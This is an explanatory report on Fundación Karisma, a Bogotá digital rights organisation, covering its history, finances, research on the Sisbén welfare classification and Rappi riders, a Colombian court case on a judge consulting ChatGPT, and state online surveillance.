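# Fundación Karisma: digital rights and artificial intelligence in Colombia

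## What Fundación Karisma is and who pays for it

Fundación Karisma is a civil society organisation in Bogotá, Colombia, that works on digital rights, meaning privacy, free expression, access to knowledge and other human rights when people need digital technology to exercise them. Its staff study how the Colombian state and private companies use that technology, and they argue for changes before Congress, ministries, courts and international bodies. Héctor Botero, an engineer, started the foundation in 2003 to work on education. His daughter Carolina Botero, a lawyer, gave it its present mission after she became director in 2014. By 2024 it had about forty people and an income of about USD 727,000, roughly three quarters of it in grants from foreign organisations.

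### From education to digital rights

In a notice about its board, Fundación Karisma describes Héctor Botero as an industrial engineer who made his career as an entrepreneur. Some of the early work began before the foundation existed, under a project called Kimera. According to *Fundación Karisma*, a profile by the artists' defence group Artists at Risk Connection, Kimera produced educational and multimedia titles between 1985 and 2006, and Karisma absorbed it in 2016. Karisma's staff then installed local networks, also called Kimera, in rural schools with little or no internet, so that pupils could read Wikipedia and lesson material offline. Héctor Botero was still coordinating this work in 2022, but Karisma has since handed it to Corporación Frutos de Utopía.

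Carolina Botero counts herself among the founders of Fundación Karisma but credits her father with its creation and early years. In the 2023 annual report, which opens with her farewell letter, she writes that she took over a small local organisation with a mandate for education through technology, and that she and her father agreed in 2014 to change its mission (Fundación Karisma, 2024). Her own field was open science and access to knowledge, with privacy and free expression coming later. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Carolina Botero* lists a seat on the board of Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free copyright licences.

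Karisma became known abroad through a campaign in that first field. Diego Gómez, a Colombian student, was criminally prosecuted for posting a master's thesis online, and Karisma campaigned in his defence under the slogan "Sharing is not a crime". A court acquitted him in December 2017, and Index on Censorship, a British free-speech organisation, gives Karisma part of the credit. In November 2018 the open-access conference OpenCon gave Gómez and Karisma its Next Generation Leadership Award. Index on Censorship's *Fundación Karisma* (2019) reports that Karisma then won the 2019 Freedom of Expression Award for digital activism. By then Karisma was also running Machitroll Alert, a campaign begun in 2015 that uses humour to respond to sexist abuse online.

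Botero announced in 2023 that she would leave. According to Fundación Karisma's *Press Release 01-2024* (2024), Botero stepped down voluntarily, and María Catalina Moreno and Juan Diego Castañeda became co-directors on 1 February 2024. Both already worked at Karisma. Moreno had coordinated projects, and Castañeda had coordinated research and then run the organisation for some months as a trial. Botero stayed on as an adviser, and the 2024 staff list places her in the digital security laboratory. Moreno and Castañeda signed the 2024 annual report, which they wrote in 2025. They probably still lead Karisma, since their appointment was still the latest leadership news in January 2026 on Fundación Karisma's *Juan Diego Castañeda*, the web page that collects posts by and about him.

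The handover also changed the board, which oversees the directors. In 2018, four of the seven board members had the surname Botero, and the director was the founder's daughter. In 2023, the founder was the only Botero on the six-member board.

### Programmes and laboratory

Since at least 2022, Karisma has divided its work into four programmes. "Autonomy and dignity" covers digital identity and the use of personal data, including the welfare classification system Sisbén. "Civic participation" covers elections, protest and state surveillance. "Social inclusion" covers online expression, gender violence and internet access, and "democratisation of knowledge and culture" covers copyright, open science and digital heritage. The boundaries between the programmes are loose. In 2023 the staff ran 27 projects across 14 subjects, and AI took a central place that year although it had no programme of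 its own.

Karisma runs K+Lab, a digital security and privacy laboratory, alongside its programmes. Karisma traces the laboratory to 2016, when staff saw that some privacy problems needed engineers as well as lawyers; Artists at Risk Connection puts its founding in 2017. Fundación Karisma's *Informe de gestión* (2019), the annual report for 2018, describes some of the laboratory's work. Its engineers tested the website of the state agency for victims of the armed conflict and sent the agency their findings. They also checked the sites of the five main presidential candidates for tools that track visitors. After attackers hit the site of Cuestión Pública, a news outlet that had published corruption stories, the engineers assessed the damage and recommended defences. The laboratory also trains activists and sells some of its services, which is relevant to the accounts below.

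### How Karisma works

*Informe de gestión 2024* (Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez) describes Karisma's method as monitoring, then research, then advocacy.

Karisma's monitoring consists mostly of reading bills. It followed 54 bills that mentioned technology in the legislative year 2023–2024, and 75 in the part of the next year that the report covers. Technology is a side issue in many of them. A bill may, for example, create an online platform for reporting crimes. Eight dealt with AI. According to Castañeda and his co-authors, members of Congress often admit in debate that they lack expertise in these matters. This helps explain why a small organisation with engineers on its staff is invited to hearings.

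Karisma combines legal and social analysis with technical analysis in its research, because a lawyer can say what a rule requires, but an engineer has to say whether a system can do it and where it is likely to fail. The staff worked on 22 studies in 2024 and published seven. In one of them, Karisma looked at how a November 2022 cyberattack on Sanitas, a health insurer with almost five million members, affected women who look after sick relatives. The attackers had encrypted the insurer's systems, so patients could no longer get appointments and medicines authorised in the normal way.

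Karisma takes its findings to people who can act on them. In 2023 it presented the Sanitas research to a United Nations working group on digital security, and it says Colombia's delegation publicly backed it. In Colombia, it helped draft a bill against online gender violence in 2024, but later opposed the bill because it believed amendments served members of Congress more than victims and opened the way to limits on free expression. Karisma and its allies campaigned until the sponsors withdrew the bill, and they are now working on a new one. Karisma also negotiated with the riot police, which led to an agreement to publish data on each deployment, including the munitions officers used and any injuries. These examples come from Karisma's annual reports, which probably favour successes because funders read them. The court rulings in the following sections are a harder test of its influence.

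### The tutela and the statutory law

Two Colombian legal instruments come up again and again in Karisma's work.

The tutela is a court action open to everyone under article 86 of the 1991 Constitution. A person who believes that a public authority is violating or threatening a fundamental right can ask any judge for protection, without a lawyer, and the judge has ten days to rule. A tutela can be brought against a private company only in some situations, for instance where the company provides a public service or the claimant has no real means of defence against it. Normally the claimant must also have no other adequate court action, unless waiting for one would cause irreparable harm. Either side can appeal. Every tutela judgment then goes to the Constitutional Court, which selects a small fraction for review. Through these reviews, one person's complaint can become a rule that other judges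 follow. Outside organisations can send the Court their opinion at that stage.

Under articles 152 and 153 of the Constitution, Congress must use a statutory law (*ley estatutaria*) to regulate fundamental rights. Such a law is hard to pass because more than half of each chamber's full membership must vote for it and Congress must finish within a single legislative year. The Constitutional Court then examines the text before the president can sign it, whereas an ordinary law reaches the Court only if somebody challenges it. The Court can strike down an ordinary law if Congress should have passed it as a statutory one. Karisma gave technical advice on a statutory bill to reform the intelligence services, and the bill's sponsors had to file it a second time in September 2024. A statutory bill on the right to protest was still pending when Karisma reported on that year.

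### The accounts

Karisma publishes its income by type of source. Core funding supports the organisation as a whole, and the directors can spend it on salaries, rent or a subject no donor has asked for. Project funding pays for a piece of work that Karisma and the funder agreed on in advance. Corporate funding comes from companies. The rest is mostly consultancy fees, office rent from other groups and returns on savings.

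Wellspring Philanthropic Fund, an American foundation, was the only core funder in 2024. The CyberPeace Institute and The Christensen Fund also gave core funding in the previous two years, and before them Open Society Foundation was the largest known funder. Project funders in 2024 included Internews (which supports independent media), Privacy International, Global Partners Digital, American University, the Chilean group Derechos Digitales and the New Venture Fund. The corporate funding came from Google Colombia and Meta. Apple was listed as a funder in 2018 and 2021.

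The table shows four years of accounts, converted to dollars at each year's average exchange rate. The dollar amount for core funding is its share multiplied by total income.

| Year | Income (USD) | Spending (USD) | Core share | Core funding (USD) | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 932,000 | 667,000 | 65.8% | 613,000 | 6.6% |
| 2022 | 616,000 | 937,000 | 20.4% | 125,000 | 7.0% |
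| 2023 | 960,000 | 923,000 | 46.3% | 445,000 | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 727,000 | 881,000 | 9.8% | 71,000 | 6.0% |

Core funding fell by about USD 373,000, or 84%, between 2023 and 2024. Project funding rose by about USD 145,000, which offset less than half of that loss, and its share of income grew from 35% to 66.2%. Spending exceeded income by about USD 154,000, and Karisma covered the difference from institutional funds. Castañeda and his co-authors attribute the gap to the change of directors and the work of putting the organisation's internal rules and finances in order.

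The 2024 report understates the fall in core funding because its "2023" column repeats the shares that the previous year's report gives for 2022. Core funding therefore seems to fall from 20.4% of income to 9.8%, when it really fell from 46.3%. The same error leads Castañeda and colleagues to describe a marked drop in Karisma's consultancy work outside K+Lab, from 10.1% of income to 2.7%. The true share for 2023 was 2.0%, so income from that work was almost flat, at a little over USD 19,000 in both years. The 2022 figures are uncertain too, because Karisma's report for that year puts core funding at 28.7%, not 20.4%.

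Some of the swing comes from timing, because Karisma books a grant when the money arrives, even if it is meant for later years. Open Society sent USD 400,000 in this way in 2021. In 2022 Karisma used Open Society money to buy its office for about COP 1,000 million (about USD 235,000), including taxes and building work. That purchase explains most of the amount by which spending exceeded income that year. Core funding was about 39% of income over the four years, but the 2024 share was far below that average, and two of the three core funders of 2023 were no longer listed.

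This left Karisma vulnerable in 2025. The United States froze most of its foreign aid that January, and both Internews and the National Democratic Institute, a K+Lab client, had relied heavily on US government money. Castañeda and his co-authors write that international cooperation, which had supported most of their work, changed at an unimaginable speed, and that Karisma cut its 2025 spending because it had fewer projects. They do not name any government. Karisma's 2025 accounts do not seem to be public yet, so the size of the loss is unknown.

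### What the money could do to its independence

The obvious concern is that corporate donors could influence Karisma's work. Karisma studies the conduct of platforms run by Google and Meta, and some of the technology companies that fund it may want the same copyright exceptions as it does. Corporate donors gave only about USD 44,000 in 2024, even counting a donation channelled through the Global Giving Foundation, and their share of Karisma's funding has halved since 2018, when Google and Apple supplied 11.7%. Karisma also criticised platforms in 2024, while Meta was a donor. Its study of advertising on social networks found that platforms block civil society campaigns for mentioning abortion or drugs, and called for a review of the rules. Funders could still influence less visible choices, such as which studies Karisma never begins, and published work cannot settle whether they do.

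Dependence on project grants looks like the larger problem. Under Colombian accounting rules, Karisma records project money as a liability until it has spent it as agreed with the funder. In 2024 it recorded about USD 629,000 of its 727,000 this way. Staff paid from such grants can report what they find, but foreign funders have a large say in what they study, and a subject that matters only in Colombia may go unfunded. Officials who dislike a finding can also dismiss it by pointing to the foreign money, however good the work is. The funding makes some praise of Karisma harder to weigh too, because Privacy International, which describes it as dedicated to the good use of technology, pays for some of its projects.

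In its *Impacto K Informe de gestión 2021*, Fundación Karisma said it aimed to avoid depending on a few funders, or even on one. It proposed spreading large core grants over several years and selling more consultancy, above all through K+Lab, because fees leave it free to choose its subjects. Consultancy rose from 11.7% of income in 2021 to 18.6% in 2022, then fell to 3.9% in 2023 and was 4.6% in 2024. Karisma attributes the fall partly to the transfer of the education laboratory, but that laboratory had earned only 1.8% of income in 2022. The co-directors now call finding other sources of income their main challenge and say Karisma must stop depending exclusively on project funds and international cooperation.

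## Automated decisions about people: welfare scores, delivery apps and court rulings

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or strongly shapes one. It can be hard to tell when software "strongly shapes" a decision, because almost every official and company now uses software at some stage of deciding. It helps to ask who actually decides and what the affected person can contest. The answers differ across three Colombian cases that Karisma has worked on. Sisbén classifies households, and welfare programmes then apply the classification. The delivery company Rappi lets its app suspend riders. In January 2023, a judge asked ChatGPT questions for a ruling that he signed himself.

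### Sisbén

Colombia has used Sisbén since 1995 as its main instrument for choosing who receives social assistance. The National Planning Department designs the method and the municipalities apply it, according to the Colombian outlet Sur. A household asks its municipality for a survey, and an interviewer records facts about the home and the people in it. The department's software turns the answers into a classification. In older versions this was a number from 0 for the poorest households to 100 for the richest, according to Universidad de los Andes. The current version, Sisbén IV, has four groups: A for extreme poverty, B for moderate poverty, C for households at risk of poverty and D for everyone else. Each group has numbered subgroups, so a family may be A4 or B1. Sisbén does not pay benefits itself, and each social programme chooses which groups it accepts.

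Sisbén is an automated decision system, even though officials set every rule in it, because nobody has to decide whether a particular family can do without help. The department chose the formula, the municipality collected the answers and the programme chose the cut-off. A family can correct a fact or ask for a new survey, but it can hardly challenge the weight that the formula gives to that fact.

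The state defends Sisbén mainly by arguing that targeting puts the neediest people first and makes social spending more efficient. Officials wanted a new version because they saw faults in both the method and the data quality of Sisbén III, whose database dated from 2011. The method covered only living standards, so it was a poor indicator of what a household could earn. Its weights were also out of date, and it ignored differences in poverty between regions.

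*Experimenting with poverty* (López and Castañeda, 2020) describes the remedy that the planning department chose in 2016, which was to have the algorithm predict a household's "income-generating capacity". This prediction is based on what similar people tend to earn, whereas a formula for living standards scores what the family has. A family can therefore fit the profile of people who earn an income and still have none.

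Joan López did this research, titled "Experimentando con la pobreza" in Spanish, for Karisma under Castañeda's coordination. He analysed the changes that let the state use more data to profile people, and then two projects for exploiting the data of people on the register. In the abstract, Karisma, an advocacy group, calls both projects examples of social injustice and argues that they potentially go against data protection law.

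Karisma's later research on Sisbén relies on regulations and their drafts, Constitutional Court judgments, information requests, state contracts, training materials and figures from public databases. These sources are good evidence of what the state planned and disclosed, but much weaker evidence of how many poor families the formula leaves out.

Outside evidence on errors is incomplete too. Sur reports that the share of Colombians registered in Sisbén rose from 64.4% in 2011 to 75% in 2018, and that among the four largest cities it ranged from 51% in Bogotá to 84% in Barranquilla. It also found little correlation between the registered share and multidimensional poverty, an index that counts deprivations such as poor schooling or housing. These figures suggest that Sisbén registration tracks poverty poorly, but they do not show that the wrong people get benefits, because a registered family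 may have a classification too high for any programme. The poverty index was also old by then, since it came from the 2005 census.

Better evidence of fraud comes from *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), a study of the early Sisbén by the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover. They found that a suspicious number of households began to score just below the eligibility threshold at about the time local officials received the formula. This supports the state's worry about cheating and is the best argument for keeping the formula secret. Karisma's worry that people cannot challenge a calculation they cannot see is also reasonable, since secrecy does not help a family that the state has misclassified.

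The Constitutional Court later ordered the state, in judgment T-067 of 2025, to give the lawyer Juan Carlos Upegui the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. Upegui brought that case, not Karisma. CoronApp had no eligibility threshold that people could game, so the judgment probably does not settle whether the state must publish the Sisbén formula.

Karisma has also studied claimants who turn to social media to make sense of their classification (*El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales*, 2022). López, who moved to Tilburg University in the Netherlands after more than four years of this work, used the Sisbén case to write a guide to fair data use in social protection (López Solano, in *Datos y dignidad*).

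Karisma and Privacy International made a submission on the subject to the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty before an official visit to Colombia. Privacy International reports that the rapporteur afterwards urged that the classification should not lead to automatic or immediate exclusion, particularly of vulnerable people, and lists this as a result of the submission. The timing is consistent with that, but rapporteurs hear from many groups on such visits, so the submission's influence is hard to establish.

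Congress provided for the Universal Income Registry in article 70 of Law 2294 of 2023, and the state wants to use it to allocate subsidies. Karisma commented on the planning department's draft decree that year, and says it wanted the registry to be transparent, the technology not to exclude people, and the affected communities to keep their autonomy. The registry could improve on Sisbén if it used people's actual income instead of a prediction. But many poor Colombians work informally, and people whose earnings leave no record may struggle to prove that they earn little.

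### Rappi and its riders

Riders for Rappi, the largest delivery app in Colombia, deal with the company's software on every delivery, whereas a Sisbén classification may stay the same for years. In *Cómo domar el algoritmo* ("How to tame the algorithm"), Castañeda (2022) examined what riders thought of how the app collected and used their data. He did the research with Laura Castro for a project led by Simon Fraser University and funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre.

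Castañeda and Castro interviewed riders individually and ran a WhatsApp group with eight of them, working online because of the pandemic. They recruited the participants through UNIDAPP, a union of platform workers, and five worked in Cali. Castañeda dates the fieldwork to 2020 in one place and to March to October 2021 in another, and the later date is probably right because it includes exact months. Eight riders recruited through a union can explain how a problem arises but not how common it is, and they are likely to be more critical than the average rider.

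Their main complaint was blocked accounts. Rappi could suspend riders for hours, for days or permanently, and told them only that they had broken the terms and conditions. One woman said that when customers called her rude, the company believed them and never asked for her side. Suspended riders can lose their whole income. In an earlier survey by the Universidad del Rosario's labour observatory, which Castañeda cites, 81% of Rappi riders worked only for Rappi and 59% were the main earners in their households.

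The riders also said that support disappeared when they needed it. In Cali, a customer kept claiming that his food had not arrived. The app automatically gave him credit, which he spent on more orders, and took the cost from the riders. At least eleven of them went to his house, called the police and refused to leave until he paid. According to a Twitter post that Castañeda quotes, Rappi suspended a rider for seven days in February 2022 because he had stopped to help a colleague who was fatally injured in a traffic accident.

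The third set of complaints was about how the app assigned and priced work. Riders said it sent them to collect orders more than five kilometres away when other riders were already waiting near the shop. One described a bonus offer of a little over 20,000 pesos (about four US dollars, by Castañeda's conversion) for seven deliveries, which did not adjust for long distances or slow shops. Wrong addresses could lead to a failed delivery and then an automatic block. Castañeda concludes that the app coordinates riders, shops and customers badly. The riders' accounts support this, but he did not have Rappi's data, so he could not check how often these failures happened.

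Castañeda records no reply from Rappi. The company generally maintains that riders are free to choose. Its commercial director, Sebastián Ruales, told another researcher that Rappi shows riders when demand is high and they decide whether to work. But one of Castañeda's interviewees said riders got no work unless they reserved a slot or switched on automatic acceptance, which, if accurate, leaves them little choice in practice.

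Other research is consistent with these complaints, though it does not test them individually. *The job insecurity of innovation, the case of Rappi in Colombia* (2024) treats Rappi as an example of algorithmic management that makes work precarious. Bedoya-Dorado and Díaz-Bambula (2026), in *Éxito empresarial y condiciones de trabajo precario*, analysed 90 news items on Colombian delivery platforms and found stories of business success competing with stories of precarious work. Fairwork (2023), a project that rates working conditions on platforms, assessed eleven companies in Colombia and found marked disparities, which is a reason not to blame every fault on apps in general.

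Castañeda's proposal is interesting because he sets aside the question that dominates the debate, whether riders are employees. Members of Congress had introduced at least eight bills on platforms since 2018, and none had become law. The bills dealt mainly with who should pay for social security. Castañeda argues that a rider could win employee status and still face an unexplained block. He therefore asked the ministry for information and communications technologies to regulate the software directly. Under his plan, platforms would have to:

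- measure distances accurately and pay for them at the rate the app has set;
- take account of risks such as weather and unsafe neighbourhoods, both in setting pay and in punishing cancellations;
- let riders report problems during a delivery and reach someone when they are blocked;
- give clear reasons for a suspension and an effective way to challenge it.

He borrowed parts of this from Europe, where Spain had given workers a right to know about algorithms that affect their conditions and Italy's data protection authority had fined a delivery company that gave riders no human review. The plan is modest enough that companies might accept it, but its legal basis looks weaker. Castañeda describes the ministry's power as protecting users of digital services, and Rappi could answer that a dispute about work falls outside it. Separating the two questions also has a drawback, because an explanation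 helps a rider contest a block, but employee status would bring protection against dismissal as well.

Congress eventually dealt with both questions in its labour reform, Law 2466 of 2025. The law has rules on delivery workers' status and social security, and it requires platforms to inform workers about automated systems and provide human supervision.

### The judge who consulted ChatGPT

The ChatGPT case is the hardest to fit to the definition, because a judge signed the decision and took responsibility for it. The case began when the mother of a boy with autism brought a tutela against their health insurer, saying it charged fees for his care and had not answered her request for transport to his therapies. A municipal judge ruled for her in December 2022, and an appeal judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023.

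The appeal judge wrote that he would use AI to extend his arguments. He copied into the ruling four questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers. He asked whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether the fees were a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. The answers broadly supported the mother. But ChatGPT attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, while the Constitutional Court relied on two other laws and a decree in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024).

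This case also involved Sisbén. The mother had said that she was in group B1, moderate poverty, but when the Constitutional Court checked the register in March 2024, she was listed in A4, extreme poverty. Her group may have changed in between, or she may have misread it. Either way, the Court described the family as extremely poor when it explained why the insurer had to pay for transport, so a welfare classification can evidently matter in decisions well outside welfare.

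The Constitutional Court at first declined to review the case. Two of its justices and the Ombudsman's Office asked it to reconsider because Colombia had no rules on judges' use of AI. The court took the case in June 2023, then sent questions to universities, state bodies, OpenAI and civil society groups. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the judiciary, replied that it had issued no guidelines, had trained nobody and knew of no court that used AI tools.

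Castañeda, de Brigard and colleagues (2023) responded on behalf of Karisma and El Veinte, a Colombian organisation that defends free expression. They explained that a language model calculates a plausible sequence of words with no guarantee that the result is true, so it can produce precedents that do not exist. A search engine lets users see the sources and choose among them, but ChatGPT produces a finished text, and a judge who wants to check it has to do the research anyway. Castañeda and colleagues therefore doubted that responsible use would save much time.

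It followed that a judge stays responsible for every error in a ruling, including errors that come from the software, and should not ask ChatGPT what to decide. Castañeda and colleagues objected in particular to the question about granting tutelas. They thought it went beyond what the tool can do and could compromise the judge's own judgment, because people tend to trust a machine's output. They also cited a badly configured program in Britain that counted debts as assets in maintenance disputes between former spouses. Courts ruled on 2,200 cases using those figures.

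Nevertheless, they opposed a ban. Nobody can detect AI-written text with certainty, because changing a few words will defeat a detector. They cited a judge in Peru and an electoral magistrate in Mexico whose use of ChatGPT became known only because both had disclosed it. Punishing such judges would lead others to hide their use of it, and then nobody could check what the software had contributed.

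They also told the Court that this was the wrong case for general guidelines, because the outcome was correct, existing case law supported it, and the mother had suffered no harm from ChatGPT. A court that studied only this case would probably underestimate the risks. They wanted a wider regulatory debate with public participation and an analysis of the effects on human rights. In the meantime, they thought existing disciplinary law could deal with most misuse. Karisma sent a second submission when the Court asked further questions.

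On 2 August 2024, the Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had already reached and justified his decision when he turned to ChatGPT. On this reasoning, ChatGPT was not an automated decision system in this case, but it would have been one if the judge had asked it first and adopted its answer. The Court also found that the judge had respected privacy by keeping personal data out of his questions, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

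The weak point in the Court's finding is the evidence that the judge decided before consulting ChatGPT. The Court relied on the order of the arguments in the written ruling, and the judge testified that he had decided first. But a judge can write the reasoning in any order, and one who had let ChatGPT decide would have good reason to give the same testimony. The finding is plausible here because the legal question was easy, but a judge who let ChatGPT decide a difficult case could easily pass the same test.

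The Court also told all judges to follow twelve principles, including transparency, verification, privacy and human control. Under the ruling, AI may help with administration, summaries and correcting text, but it may not replace a judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence or deciding cases. The Court gave the council four months to issue guidelines and asked it to identify cases in which judges had used AI.

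Karisma and the Court therefore agreed on most points: judges may use AI, they must disclose it and check the results, and they remain responsible. This does not prove that Karisma persuaded the Court. The Universidad de los Andes, for example, also opposed a ban and asked for guidelines, although it advised judges not to use ChatGPT in drafting decisions. The one clear trace of Karisma's filing is a sentence on how the digitalisation of justice must respect rights and weigh the risks of each new technology. The Court repeats it almost word for word in its instructions to the council, without naming Karisma there.

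Karisma and the Court disagreed about whether this case was the right occasion to set principles on AI. The Court accepted that debate on AI in the courts should be broad and participatory, and it warned that general rules on AI would probably have unworkable definitions. It still used an easy case to set principles for the whole judiciary. That choice has some merit, because judges were already using ChatGPT, the council had done nothing about it, and a participatory process could have taken years. Karisma's objection also has merit, because the Court never had to apply its principles to a ruling that AI had damaged.

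The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura sent the ruling to all judicial staff in October 2024 with a plain-language guide, *Divulgación y ABC de la Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), and adopted guidelines that December. In a later case involving a more harmful use of AI, the Supreme Court's civil chamber sanctioned a lawyer who had filed non-existent legal material from an AI tool without checking it (order AC739-2026, as reported by El Cronista). In 2023, Karisma had warned the Constitutional Court about invented precedents. The Supreme Court caught the lawyer's invented material because it had to examine the filing, but an invented precedent in a judge's own ruling may go unnoticed unless one of the parties looks it up.

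## Surveillance by the Colombian state

People under state surveillance usually never learn of it, so they cannot contest it. Karisma's staff therefore start by reading public purchasing contracts to find out what the security agencies are able to do, and then look for the law that allows it. The state intercepts the communications of particular people, monitors what the public posts online, and identifies people by their faces and fingerprints. Colombian law regulates these practices very unevenly.

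### Interception and phone searches

Fundación Karisma's *Chécheres, juguetes y armas* ("Junk, toys and weapons") is a partial inventory of nine technologies available to the National Police. Karisma compiled it in 2023 from contracts, official answers to its information requests and press reports. For each one, the researchers explain what they know, what worries them and what they would change.

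The police can intercept ordinary calls and text messages because neither is encrypted in Colombia. If they have the phone itself, they can also use forensic software to copy everything on it, including chats, photos and contacts. The strictest rules apply to this software, which officers may use only in a judicial investigation and on a prosecutor's order. A judge must review the search within 24 hours. In the street, officers may ask only for the IMEI, the number that identifies the handset. Karisma reports that officers searched and seized phones without justification during the 2021 protests. It says they could have copied the contents but offers no evidence that they did.

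Fundación Karisma found no Colombian regulation of IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them, and wants judges to authorise their use. They collect the SIM card numbers of everyone in the area, which the police can match to names in the phone register. At a protest, this would give the police a list of those present. Some models also capture calls and texts, though not the content of WhatsApp or Signal messages. Karisma considers openness about how the judicial police monitor and intercept communications even more important than limits on these devices, because prosecutors can do much of the same through their direct access to the phone companies' networks. Karisma describes no use of AI in any of these tools.

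The state also tracks some of the people it protects. The car it assigned to the journalist Claudia Julieta Duque for her safety had a GPS device. Fundación Karisma told the Constitutional Court that the state had not shown why it needed a constant record of her location.

### Cyber-patrolling

Cyber-patrolling (*ciberpatrullaje*) is the police term for monitoring what people publish online. It became controversial during the 2021 national strike, when mass protests began over a tax reform. Several security agencies formed a joint cybersecurity command post, the PMU-Ciber, and watched posts about the protests. According to a column by Carolina Botero, they spent 21,647 hours on this in 36 days, the equivalent of about 25 people watching around the clock. The police also labelled posts true or false, including some in which people reported human rights abuses.

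The legal basis for cyber-patrolling is weak. Police Resolution 05839 of 2015 tasks the police cyber centre with identifying cybersecurity threats. Article 242B of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows undercover agents online, but only in investigations of organised crime and under a judge's control. Fundación Karisma argues that neither rule covers the general monitoring of protest, and that only Congress can authorise a practice that restricts fundamental rights. The army has also said that it cyber-patrols, although the resolution mentions only the police.

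Karisma made this argument in *Cuando el Estado vigila* ("When the state watches"), a study it published in February 2023 with support from Privacy International. To find out what the agencies in the command post had bought, the researchers traced 60 technology procurement processes and sent information requests to ten state bodies. Only three replied with a contract, one each. Others, including the army and the Defence Ministry, said they had found no such purchases, although Karisma already had a contract in almost every case. The researchers then chose five contracts for legal and technical analysis.

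| Buyer | Year | Purchase | Supplier | Cost (COP million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 2016 | Open-source system for intelligence | Gamma Ingenieros | 370 |
| Criminal investigation police | 2019 | Platform for cyber-patrolling | Deinteko | 3,991 |
| Joint Cyber Command | 2020 | Access to a platform made by Sixgill | Deinteko | 398 |
| Police intelligence | 2021 | Phoenix, an AI-based system | Newsat and Mollitiam Industries | 4,292 |
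| Attorney General's Office | 2022 | Licence update for Tangles | Deinteko | 1,088 |

Together the contracts cost a little under USD 3 million at the exchange rates of the time. The army figure is a probable reading of a misprint in Karisma's table.

All five systems gather and analyse openly available information, a practice called open-source intelligence, or OSINT. A program called a crawler opens a web page, copies it, follows every link and repeats the process. Other programs record conversations in chat channels. The software then sorts this material by topic or by the apparent mood of a post, and alerts the operator when a chosen subject comes up. The operator can then identify the people behind the posts and map their contacts.

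AI is used at the sorting stage. The police bought Phoenix explicitly as a "cyber-intelligence system based on artificial intelligence", and its suppliers describe it as a system for mass monitoring of the internet. It runs on the police's own servers, so officers can combine posts with data they already hold. Fundación Karisma gives the example of the hashtag #ParoNacional ("national strike"), for which Phoenix could find the most active users, sort them into groups and build profiles of where they live and which events they plan to attend. Karisma doubts how accurate the results would be, but inaccuracy would offer people little protection, since a wrong profile can also lead the police to visit someone's home.

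Some of the contract terms are hard to reconcile with reading only public information. The criminal investigation police asked for fake accounts, created in bulk, that would "seem human" to the platforms' checks. They also asked for anonymous searches that leave no log. The fake accounts can join closed Facebook groups, and without a log no judge can later reconstruct what an officer looked at.

The study documents what surveillance the state can carry out much better than what it has carried out. Karisma admits that it does not know whether prosecutors use Tangles only with the required authorisation. The study's most damaging evidence is the contract in which the army wanted to learn what people were saying about it and to monitor sources it considered "competition or the enemy". But that contract dates from 2016, three years before the period the study was meant to cover, and Karisma interprets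 it partly through the supplier's later advertising. It shows how the army thought about critics in 2016 but provides little evidence about surveillance during the 2021 strike.

Better evidence of actual abuse comes from outside Karisma. In 2020 the magazine *Semana* revealed the "secret folders", files in which army intelligence had profiled journalists and others, partly using information from social networks. Ospina Celis and Upegui Mejía cite this case in *Inteligencia estatal en internet y redes sociales*, a study for the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, and observe that online intelligence work usually goes unnoticed.

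After studying the police, Fundación Karisma examined the Attorney General's Office during the strikes of 2019 and 2021 in *Se están metiendo en el perfil de al lado* (2025) ("They are getting into the profile next door"). The researchers conclude that cyber-patrolling, digital evidence and internal directives led prosecutors to treat protest as terrorism. This matters because a post does more harm when it ends up in a criminal case than when an officer only reads it. Rights & Security International's *Partner Report* presents the same conclusion, but that organisation funded the research, so this is not independent confirmation.

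The practice also occurs elsewhere in Latin America. CELE, a centre for free-expression studies at the University of Palermo in Argentina, coordinated a comparative field study of OSINT in the region, with Karisma as a partner. The study found that information collected this way sometimes goes into intelligence reports, which may include profiles of citizens. Alsur, a regional coalition to which Karisma belongs, has proposed a human rights framework for communications surveillance in Latin America.

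### Can reading public posts violate privacy?

The security agencies have a respectable argument for cyber-patrolling. Jorge Luis Vargas, who directed the police during the strike, compared it to an ordinary patrol on the internet. An officer needs no warrant to look around a square or read a newspaper, and a person who posts publicly has chosen to let strangers read the post. Some people announce violence or sell illegal goods openly online. Some protesters in 2021 were violent, and police who ignored public threats would be failing at their job. Fundación Karisma accepts that it is not absurd for the authorities to monitor networks to prevent and prosecute threats.

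Karisma replies that monitoring people on a large scale is a different kind of act from patrolling. Software can easily record the names of thousands of people, keep them for years and combine them with other records, which an officer on patrol does not do. The combined record may reveal things those people never published, such as a home address, a circle of friends or the person behind an anonymous account. Karisma adds that people who expect the state to watch them will say less, a concern the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights raised after visiting Colombia in 2021.

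This reply is convincing when police profile people but rather weak when they only read posts. An officer who searches a hashtag for threats and keeps nothing hardly intrudes on anyone's private life, but compiling a dossier on everyone who used the hashtag does intrude, even if every post was public. The comparison with a street patrol fails for fake accounts in closed groups, because the information there was never public.

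Karisma overreaches when it writes that these tools normally affect the rights of most internet users even with controls and proportionate use. If affecting those rights always violated them, no law could make the tools acceptable, yet Karisma asks for a law that would permit some uses. It is more defensible when it argues that Congress should decide who may collect what, for which crimes and for how long. The police could accept that without giving up ordinary online patrols.

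### Faces, fingerprints and predictions

Biometric identification uses measurements of physical features, such as a face or a fingerprint, to establish who someone is. The police have a system called ABIS, which uses AI to compare an image of a face with stored images and look for a likely match. The images can come from any source, including a bystander's phone.

ABIS connects to the biometric database of the Registraduría, the civil registry that issues identity cards. The state collected these faces and fingerprints from ordinary citizens to issue those cards, much as it collected Sisbén data for welfare, and the police can now search them for suspects. The Registraduría told Karisma that only the police and the Attorney General's Office may search the database, under agreements from 2017 and 2018. Karisma could not find out which police units have access or whether they need a judge's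 order.

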